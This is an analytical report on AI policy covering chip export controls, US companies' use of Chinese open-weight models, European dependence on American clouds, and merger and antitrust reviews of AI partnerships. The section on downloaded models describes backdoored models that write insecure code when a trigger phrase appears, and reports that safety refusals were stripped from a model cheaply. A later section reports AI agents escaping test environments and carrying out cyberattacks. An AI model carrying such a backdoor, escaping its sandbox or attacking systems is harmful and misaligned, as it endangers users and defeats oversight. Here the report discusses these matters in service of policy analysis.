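Suppose controls halve a country's stock of AI chips, from 100 units to 50, but make the stock grow by 70 per cent a year instead of 40. After about three and a half years, the country has more chips than it would have had without controls. If growth rises only to 50 per cent, this takes ten years. A government that expects the next three years of AI development to be decisive could accept the 70 per cent case, but one that expects a long rivalry should worry about it.

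Nobody knows how fast Chinese AI would have grown without the controls. Researchers could get partial evidence by comparing Chinese developers that rent chips abroad with similar ones that do not, or by checking whether the gap between American and Chinese models changes after a new rule. But the developers with access to foreign chips may also be the best managed, and companies stockpile chips when they expect a rule to tighten. American companies were also trying to stop distillation in 2026, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was a shortage of chips or less access to American models' outputs.

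### More concentration at home

Controls that keep AI capability from a rival can also concentrate it further in the country that imposes them. Suppose three countries hold 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. Counted by country, the HHI is 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400. If controls move ten percentage points from the second country to the first, the index rises to 6,600. The first country's government may want this result, but customers in the third country have lost part of their only alternative.

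A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic gains if the controls leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips, while Nvidia loses customers. Either side may be right about national security, but both have a financial interest in the controls.

China's commerce ministry called on Washington to drop the October proposal and reserved the right to take countermeasures, according to *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). China had already given its officials wider powers over technology, money and skilled staff leaving the country. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) reports that these powers extend to sending experts abroad and running training programmes there. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, warns that the rules could cut Europe off from Chinese AI expertise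 and urges it to find other partners.

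## What can be done about dependence on foreign models and clouds?

Export and investment controls apply to what leaves a country, so they do not affect the foreign models and clouds that its companies and ministries already use. American politicians worry mainly about Chinese open-weight models, which buyers can run on their own servers. Europeans worry mainly about American suppliers, from whom they usually rent both the model and the computers.

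### Chinese models in American companies

The November 2026 report by two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, covers American buyers as well as distillation. Their committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash in July, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also read internal evaluation records and held closed-door meetings with agencies, industry and academics. They wanted to know, among other things, whether American buyers had to choose between expensive or proprietary domestic models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

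Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot AI, but the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised it. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run, so all 25 together could represent as little as $125,000 of computing.

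The companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the top American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so there are no invoices or contracts showing who uses a Chinese model, and the committees had to look at downloads. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading website for open models over the preceding year. Downloads are a rough guide to use, because a test program may download the same model a thousand times while Airbnb can serve all its guests from one download. The chairmen call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive".

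### What could go wrong with a downloaded model

A Chinese developer cannot switch off weights that an American company has already downloaded. The committees also accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The remaining danger is that a developer could train the model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears, and then to write code with a security hole. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 2,700 years to test them all. In July, Senator Tom Cotton cited the possibility of such backdoors to argue for a ban on Chinese models in government agencies and their contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

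The chairmen cite independent research that found a milder problem, in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The defect matters to buyers whatever its cause, but it does not prove sabotage, because training a model to follow censorship rules could produce it by accident.

Other risks in the report come from people who misuse the models. Z.ai's newest model refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests before modifications costing an estimated $4,400, and only 3 to 6 per cent afterwards. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to strengthen defences, but a purchasing ban would not have helped the banks, because the attacker was the one using DeepSeek.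 The committees also found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek for a cyber training facility. The tender is evidence that the army finds the model useful, but it is very little evidence about whether Airbnb can safely use Qwen to summarise calls.

Companies that use a foreign model also come to rely on its next release. Some new Chinese licences require big business customers to strike a separate deal with the developer, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its strongest models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain free to download. The legal website Lawfare quotes Zixuan Li, Z.ai's product director, as saying it was necessary "to be open right now" so that people would use the company's models. That reason may weaken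 once the company has enough customers. If releases stopped, a buyer whose model was four months behind the frontier would be sixteen months behind a year later. That gap would hardly matter for summarising phone calls, but it could ruin a company that sells a programming tool.

### Is this another Huawei?

In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Carriers, especially small rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen see the same pattern in AI and think it could be worse, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

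The comparison explains well why buyers adopt the technology. A rural carrier and a delivery company both keep the savings, while other people bear part of the security risk. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predicts companies will ignore safety for a lower upfront cost (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

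Removing a model should be much easier than removing telephone equipment, however, because no one has to visit towers across the country. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. If the six-month job took four engineers at $20,000 a month each, it would cost $480,000, and $5 billion would pay for more than 10,000 such jobs. DoorDash has an interest in making the change sound easy, and its estimate covers only known uses, so the chairmen are right that someone has to find the hidden ones first.

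Buyers may also find fewer good substitutes than the carriers did. A carrier could replace Huawei with Ericsson or Nokia, both from friendly countries. A company that stops using Qwen has to accept a lower-ranked American open-weight model or pay for a closed one. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry political and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is plausible, though the experts have an obvious interest in criticizing the inquiry.

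### Why Europe worries about American suppliers

Three non-EU companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. A European ministry that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, depends on two American companies, Anthropic and Amazon, and on the US government.

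A ministry that uses an American cloud may fear that the American government could obtain its data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. The ministry can encrypt its stored files with a key that only it holds. But a model usually has to work on decrypted text, so encryption protects archived files better than data sent to an AI assistant.

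The other fear is that access could be cut off. On 3 June 2026, the Commission warned that unilateral decisions by foreign actors could disrupt services in Europe. Nine days later, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models. Using data centres in Europe would not have helped, because the order applied to the company wherever its computers were. Dependence can also affect EU policy without a cut-off. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that the United States has increased pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules, and the EU has to weigh its reliance on American suppliers when deciding how to respond.

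### The European purchasing rules

The European Commission's main response is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises what each level requires.

| Level | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider itself |
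| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | An auditor |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | An auditor |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | An auditor |

Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1. Each member state would assess which public activities matter enough to public order to need a higher level. The Commission could recognise a non-EU country as trustworthy enough for its companies to qualify for level 3. When choosing between bids for cloud services or AI systems, public buyers would also have to consider the value added in the EU. Governments would aim to award a quarter of this spending to innovative small and medium-sized companies.

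American companies already have data centres in the EU, so level 1 would probably exclude few of them. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) concludes that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build European alternatives. One reason is that the Act treats dependence as a problem of information security, even though a secure service can still come from a supplier that the buyer cannot do without.

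In March, the heads of 25 European cloud companies asked for stricter tests of ownership and "effective control", which would bring their companies more customers. Such tests would not increase the supply of chips. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) argues that what Europeans can do with AI will depend on who may train models, serve them and buy access. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* also warns that the rules could push public bodies towards certified providers that cannot support serious AI work.

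The Act was still a proposal in late November 2026. Members of the European Parliament argued on 11 November that it should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. It would apply a year after entering into force, so public buyers will have no new duties before the end of 2027. Opponents, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) reports that American cloud companies are offering European customers more local control, and that the final text may drop the draft's advantages for European competitors.

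### When the best model is not for sale

Purchasing rules cannot help a buyer if the developer will not serve it. The companies that Anthropic selected had Mythos Preview about five months before Z.ai released open weights with comparable hacking abilities. A bank with early access could use that time to find and repair weaknesses before any attacker could download a similar tool. Other banks depended on outsiders to find their weaknesses. Each could install updates that repaired widely used software, but nobody else would have checked the programs that only that bank used.

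Foreign governments have few ways to get onto such a list. The Commission's proposal would help European frontier projects obtain computing power. This may produce a substitute in some years, but it gives no access now. The Commission presented its options to Japan, Switzerland and Britain, which could become partners in joint purchasing or research. If Beijing also restricts its best models, countries outside the United States and China could be denied the most advanced models from both.

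A government could instead bargain for access, for example by making early access for its cybersecurity agency a condition of large public contracts. The EU buys enough for a developer to consider such terms, while a small country would have to join with others. But an American order could still override the contract, so it protects against the company's decisions much better than against the US government's.

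### What each response costs

| Response | Main protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban for sensitive uses | Hidden behaviour in foreign models | Dearer or weaker models, and the work of replacing old ones |
| Preference for domestic suppliers | Foreign access to data; cut-off | Higher prices or poorer service |
| Testing | Defects that testers know how to look for | Skilled staff for every new release |
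| Several suppliers | Failure or price rises at one company | Duplicate technical work and smaller discounts |
| Open weights on the buyer's own servers | Cut-off; foreign access to data | Chips, staff and somewhat older capability |

The chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. To obey such a ban, contractors have to know which models are in their software, and one using Composer 2 could have been running a Moonshot model without knowing it. The chairmen therefore also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and where they came from. The list would require some paperwork from suppliers and would be useful even without a ban. But it relies on suppliers being honest, since a heavily modified model may be hard to recognise. If the ban came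 before the list, it would mostly burden companies that had kept good records.

A preference for domestic suppliers works like insurance. Suppose a city pays an American company €10 million a year for cloud services, and a European supplier charges 15 per cent more, a premium of €1.5 million a year. If losing the American service would cost the city €30 million, the premium is worth paying only if the chance of a cut-off is above 5 per cent a year. The loss could be far larger for an emergency dispatch system than for a library catalogue. A preference therefore makes more sense for selected services than for all public purchases.

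Testing a model costs much less than replacing a supplier, but governments do not yet do it consistently. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the voluntary US review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. NIST, the US standards institute, did assess Z.ai's model and found it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. But nobody can withdraw released weights after a bad result, and testing the original model reveals little about a copy whose safeguards someone has removed.

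A second supplier protects a European buyer from a US government cutoff only if that supplier is outside the United States. Contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI would help if one of them raised its prices, but a single US order could stop both. The EU's Data Act makes it easier to switch between clouds, which lowers the cost of keeping an alternative ready.

Open weights give the best protection against a cut-off, but the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. A European ministry that wants to protect itself from an American order to cut off access may therefore end up depending on Chinese developers for new models. If the United States funded the open-weight models that the chairmen want, the ministry could download one of those instead.

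## Does competition law reach AI partnerships, investments and hiring deals?

A customer can leave one AI supplier for another only if the two are independent. Competition authorities protect that independence by using merger control to block or attach conditions to deals that join two businesses, and rules against abuse of dominance to stop a dominant company from shutting out its rivals. But cloud and chip companies have gained much of their influence over AI developers through minority stakes, supply contracts and mass hiring, and it is often unclear whether such deals count as mergers.

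### When does a deal count as a merger?

Before an authority can assess whether a deal harms competition, it usually has to show that one company has gained enough influence over another and that the deal is large enough in the authority's territory.

| | Influence required | Size required |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Decisive influence | Usually €5 billion of combined worldwide turnover, and €250 million in the EU for each of two companies |
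| Germany | Material competitive influence | National turnover thresholds, or a deal worth over €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany |
| Britain | Material influence | UK turnover of the target above £100 million (£70 million until 2025), or a combined 25 per cent share of supply |
| United States | Any purchase of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition | None for a court challenge; advance notice for most purchases above about $130 million |

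Most of these size tests depend on revenue. An AI start-up can have an excellent research team and almost no revenue, so regulators may not notice when it is sold. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*, a legal analysis, points out that hiring deals rarely reach the thresholds because they often involve only a few people from a small company.

### What Microsoft got from Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a Californian start-up that trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi. Inflection had 70 employees, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024). Two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, became chief executive and chief scientist of Microsoft's new AI division.

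Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described the rest of the deal in its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and, separately, for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It also increased a credit line to Inflection and lent the company some of its former engineers for a transition period. The CMA redacted the sums, but press reports put the total at about $650 million, or more than $9 million for each Inflection employee.

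Inflection remained a separate company. It kept Pi and its intellectual property, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Microsoft therefore argued that it had not bought a business. It said that the engineers had each chosen to accept job offers, that nobody knew in advance how many would come, and that the licence only protected them from lawsuits if they used what they already knew.

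The CMA applied a UK Supreme Court test that compares what the buyer got with what it could have got by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market. Microsoft got a team that already had a plan for consumer AI and could carry on with it, whereas an employer that recruits 70 engineers from 70 companies still has to turn them into a team. The CMA concluded that such a team may amount to a business even without other assets, because AI models soon become obsolete without the people who develop them.

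To show that the deal was large enough to review, the CMA counted visits to chatbot websites in Britain in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25 per cent of visits, of which Inflection contributed at most five percentage points. The CMA included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Without ChatGPT, the two companies would almost certainly have fallen short of 25 per cent, so Microsoft's earlier investment in OpenAI brought its later deal with Inflection under the CMA's jurisdiction.

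The CMA then cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. Pi had failed to build a lasting audience, competitors did not regard its "emotional intelligence" as much of a threat, and they could have copied any feature that became popular.

The European Commission (2024) agreed that this was a merger, saying in a statement of 18 September that the deal covered everything needed to transfer Inflection's market position to Microsoft. Because the deal did not reach the EU's turnover thresholds, the Commission had invited member states to refer it under Article 22 of the merger regulation, which allows them to pass on smaller deals that threaten competition on their territory. Seven did so. On 3 September, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company, by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. It held that a member state cannot refer a deal that it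 has no power to review itself, and all seven withdrew their requests.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then reviewed the deal under German law. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it called the deal a de facto takeover worth more than €400 million. But the authority dropped the case because too few Germans used Pi for Inflection to have substantial operations in the country.

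All three authorities regarded the deal as a merger, but only Britain could rule on it. The British share-of-supply test adds the buyer's share to the target's, so a deal for even a tiny chatbot can qualify if the buyer already has a large share. The German test requires a local presence, which a start-up worth hundreds of millions may lack.

The EU has since regained some of its lost power to review deals. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illumina Grail*, several member states have given themselves the power to call in deals below their usual thresholds, which they can then refer to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software manages AI chips, and the Commission cleared the deal in December.

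### The stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

British law distinguishes three levels of influence over a company: material influence over its policy, control of that policy in practice, and full legal control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a move from a lower level to a higher one. It became interested in Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him four days later, possibly with Microsoft's help. If Microsoft could decide who ran OpenAI, its influence might have become control.

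The CMA invited comments that December but formally launched its inquiry only on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA gave particular weight to a change made while it was investigating. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of compute, but in January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on most new capacity instead, which made OpenAI less dependent on it.

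Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. But the CMA generally has only four months to act after a deal closes or its details become known. In 2019 OpenAI was a research laboratory with no significant product, so an authority would have had to foresee ChatGPT to object. The Bundeskartellamt faced the same difficulty in 2023. It assumed that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence by 2021, but OpenAI had hardly any German business then.

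Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic without getting voting rights. In return for its initial $4 billion, Amazon got the right to be consulted on important business issues and advance notice of any takeover bid, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* did not decide whether this amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and Amazon and Anthropic did not have a 25 per cent share of any British market.

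The CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google supplied Anthropic with chips, money and customers, but none of these arrangements was exclusive. Google had held some of its rights since October 2022 under a side letter that the CMA discovered only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon. An authority that relies on companies to volunteer information can easily miss a contract like this.

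The CMA also examined Microsoft's small investment in the French developer Mistral. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024) reports that the CMA found the related agreements too minor to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft.

### What the partnerships contain

Britain's published summaries leave out many commercial terms. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) revealed more by using its power to demand documents for a market study. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

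| | Invested | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment linked to the second half of the investment |
| Google in Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

On these public figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested. Such promises make an investment cheaper for a cloud company than for other investors. If a cloud company buys $4 billion of shares and the developer spends all the money on cloud services that cost $2.5 billion to provide, the shares have effectively cost the cloud company $2.5 billion. A pension fund would have to pay the full $4 billion. One cloud company also noted that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

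Some terms could restrict competition more directly. At least one developer could not release a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company could see its partner's sales figures every week, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. An FTC summary describes another document, in which a cloud employee complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips.

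But these terms also helped OpenAI and Anthropic, which got discounted compute, engineering support and access to customers when few others could have supplied them on that scale. The staff identified possible harms from restricted access to compute and talent, high switching costs and the cloud companies' inside knowledge, but made no finding on whether the partnerships were legal.

Two of the five commissioners thought even that went too far. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, approved publication but told readers to skip the chapter on possible harms or read it with great scepticism. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He became the FTC's chairman three days later. In August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's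 significance as uncertain.

### Nvidia and Groq

American officials are now examining a licence-and-hire deal many times larger than Inflection's. In December 2025 Groq, which designs chips that run trained models quickly, granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia with other staff. The reported price is $17 billion in Kitson's *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (2026) and $20 billion in ServerNews' *Минюст США проверит сделку NVIDIA с Groq, но это ничего не изменит* (2026).

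Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report, based on two unnamed people, that the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia says the deal supports innovation. Groq continues to operate independently, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*.

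The form of the licence matters because American companies must report large purchases of shares or assets and wait before closing them. An exclusive licence usually counts as an asset, but a non-exclusive one usually does not, because the owner can still license the technology to others. Officials may disregard the form of a deal if they can prove that the parties chose it to avoid reporting. The best evidence would be internal documents showing that Nvidia first wanted to buy all of Groq, or that neither side expected Groq to find other licensees.

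The penalty for failing to report is about $53,000 a day, or some $19 million a year, roughly a thousandth of what Nvidia paid. A much greater threat is that the government could ask a court to undo the deal if it has substantially lessened competition, although a judge cannot order Ross to work for Groq again.

Nvidia's $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm was an ordinary takeover, and Nvidia abandoned it in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it and authorities in Britain and the EU opened in-depth investigations. The Groq deal, about half that size, apparently took effect without any such review.

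### Abuse of dominance

Competition law allows a company to dominate a market by having the best product, but forbids it from using that dominance to exclude rivals.

| Conduct | What it could look like in AI |
|---|---|
| Tying | Selling office software only together with the seller's own AI assistant |
| Exclusive supply | Paying phone makers to install no other chatbot |
| Refusing access | Keeping rival chatbots off a popular messaging service |
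| Self-preference | Placing the company's own AI answers above links to competitors |

European authorities normally presume that a company with more than half of a market is dominant, and American courts usually require a larger share. Dominance in frontier models would be hard to show while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another. Authorities have therefore acted mainly against companies that dominate an older market, such as search or messaging, and could use that position to win customers for their AI.

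The clearest result so far is the September 2025 ruling in the American case over Google's search monopoly. Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. Google can still pay Apple or Samsung to carry Gemini, but not on condition that they exclude ChatGPT. The government had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped this demand in March 2025.

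Meta changed WhatsApp's rules so that, from January 2026, other companies could no longer offer general-purpose AI assistants through the app's interface for businesses, while Meta's own assistant remained available. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new rules that same month. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it also intended to impose interim measures. Interim measures can preserve competition while an authority investigates. Without them, a ruling may come far too late for AI companies. The EU's case about Google's shopping service, for example, began in 2010 and ended in the courts in 2024.

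Restoring access may not be enough either, because a high fee can exclude a small chatbot company as effectively as a ban. If WhatsApp charged five cents a message and a user sent 200 messages a month, the company would owe $10 a month for a user who might pay it nothing. An authority then has to decide on a fair price.

The Commission is also investigating whether Google unfairly uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI services. A newspaper that keeps its articles out of Google's AI answers may fear also losing its place in the search results. In January 2026, Britain's CMA proposed that publishers should be able to refuse AI use of their content and still appear in search. The CMA can impose such rules because it gave Google's search business, including its AI answers, "strategic market status" in October 2025.

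The EU has a comparable law, the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms before anyone has proved an abuse. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must open Android features to competing AI assistants and share search data with rivals, including chatbot providers. In November 2025 it had opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers although they do not meet the law's usual size criteria. Gatekeeper duties could make it easier for an AI developer to leave a cloud, but they would not release the developer from a promise to spend billions there.

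*How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) lists studies of cloud computing by authorities elsewhere, including the United States, Britain and Japan. In February 2026, Japan's Fair Trade Commission inspected Microsoft's Japanese offices on suspicion that the company had made its software harder to use on competing clouds.

In China, competition law has become part of the trade conflict with the United States. The market regulator announced in September 2025, during US-China trade talks in Madrid, that Nvidia had violated the conditions of its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. The timing makes the case a poor guide to how China treats market power in general, though it does not prove that the accusation was unfounded.

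### Weak law or a competitive market?

| Deal | Authority and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany, November 2023 | Influence, but too little German business |
| Microsoft and Mistral | Britain, May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | EU, June 2024 | No control |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Britain, September 2024 | A merger; cleared |
| Microsoft and Inflection | EU, September 2024 | A merger; no power to review |
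| Amazon and Anthropic | Britain, September 2024 | Too small in Britain |
| Google and Anthropic | Britain, November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Germany, November 2024 | A merger; too few German users |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Britain, March 2025 | No move to a higher level of control |
| Nvidia and Groq | United States, reported September 2026 | Under investigation |

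None of the nine completed reviews led to a ban or conditions. Only Britain's review of Inflection reached the question of whether the deal would harm competition. The other eight ended because the authority had no power to continue, so they don't show that the deals were harmless. Joel Bamford, who heads the CMA's mergers work, warned against reading the OpenAI decision as a clean bill of health, as ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports.

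The campaign group Foxglove saw that decision as proof that the CMA had been "defanged", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. The British government had asked regulators to promote growth, and six weeks earlier it had replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business. Political pressure may have influenced the CMA, but the decision can be explained without it, because the contract had changed and the Commission had also found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

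Investigations can also change deals without a formal order. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while several authorities were examining the partnership, and six months later loosened its exclusive contract to supply OpenAI with compute. Microsoft may have wanted to reassure the authorities. But OpenAI also needed more compute than Microsoft was willing to build, which would be reason enough to change the contract.

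The market for models partly supports the authorities' restraint. Prices have fallen steeply, different companies keep taking the lead, and Anthropic now rents from three rival clouds. Nobody can tell how much better Inflection would have done alone, but it was already struggling when Microsoft hired its team. The case for restraint is much weaker for chips and clouds, where a few companies have held their positions for years. The OECD expects these structural risks to intensify and warns that acting too late may not reverse them.

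*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Narechania and Sitaraman, argues that competition cases take years, deal with one company at a time and face courts that have narrowed antitrust law over four decades. It prefers rules that apply in advance. The WhatsApp case supports the point about speed, since the Commission needed emergency powers to act effectively. But lawmakers who write rules in advance have to guess which layer of the industry will become the bottleneck.

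Some gaps in merger control are closing. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to review a deal if one company has a third of a British market and £350 million of UK turnover, even if the other company has only some link to Britain and is not a competitor. This test suits deals between cloud companies and AI developers. The leading developers have also outgrown the old thresholds. If Britain accounted for 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion, Anthropic's British revenue would be more than $650 million, several times the turnover required. Authorities could therefore review a new deal that gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic, but they may still miss the purchase of a 20-person start-up with an important idea.

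Reviewing more hiring deals as mergers would harm some start-ups and their investors. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had never before treated a deal like Inflection's as a merger in practice. Start-ups may find it hard to predict which job offers need approval. A failing company that had to wait six months for approval would lose many of its engineers anyway, and its investors would lose the licence fee. An authority could limit this harm by reviewing only deals in which most of a team moves together and the buyer also pays the old employer, two features that distinguish Inflection's deal from ordinary recruitment quite well.

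### What competition law does not cover

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the risks their technology poses to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), so the inquiry is not a monopoly case. The FTC opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, after both companies had reported that AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has no market power.

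The FTC enforces competition law and also consumer law, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices by companies of any size. The FTC could use consumer law against a developer that misled customers about safety or caused them serious harm that they could not reasonably avoid. Such a case could change how OpenAI tests its agents, but it would not by itself affect OpenAI's market share or its contract with Microsoft.

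A small company can be dangerous without market power. Suppose two developers, each with 2 per cent of the market, want to merge, and could pool their research to build a model capable of breaking into banks. The merger would add only 8 points to the HHI, far too few to worry American agencies. A competition authority would have no reason to stop the merger and might even welcome a stronger challenger to the market leaders.

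Remedies for market power can also spread dangerous capability. If an authority ordered a dominant developer to sell its best model to every rival, each of them could use it for cyberattacks or distil it. If a developer keeps such a model to a few chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, an excluded cybersecurity company might complain of a refusal to supply. Under EU law, a dominant developer could defend itself by showing an objective reason for the refusal, such as preventing attacks. To judge that defence, the authority would need technical experts as well as economists, because it would have to assess how dangerous the model was and whether the chosen customers were the safest ones.

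## Should AI developers be split from cloud companies or chartered like banks?

A competition authority usually has to wait for a deal or an abuse and then prove its case against one company. Lawmakers could instead decide in advance what AI companies may own and whom they must serve. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* proposes barring cloud companies from owning AI models and requiring them to treat all customers equally. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants a similar split and would require every AI company to hold a federal charter.

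### Why not wait for a court case?

Cloud companies sell computing to AI developers and also compete with them, which makes possible what economists call a price squeeze. For example, a cloud company might charge a rival developer $8 for the computing behind a task and sell the finished task to its own customers for $9. If the rival has another $2 of costs, it loses $1 on every task at that price, even if its model is just as good.

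American antitrust law offers the rival little help. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a case in which internet providers accused AT&T of squeezing them in this way. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to sell to its competitors, and so did not have to leave them room for a profit. A developer may also hesitate to sue the company that runs its computers.

Narechania and Sitaraman also worry that cloud companies will copy smaller companies' products. In 2019 Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product from a much smaller company. MongoDB has still grown several-fold since then, so a cloud company's copy does not always put the original developer out of business.

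### A rule for each layer

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers and take most of their tools from the law on railways, telephones and other utilities.

| Layer | Main tools |
|---|---|
| Chips | Subsidies that help new producers; equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
| Clouds | Separation from models and applications; public prices and equal access; easier switching; a public or cooperative cloud |
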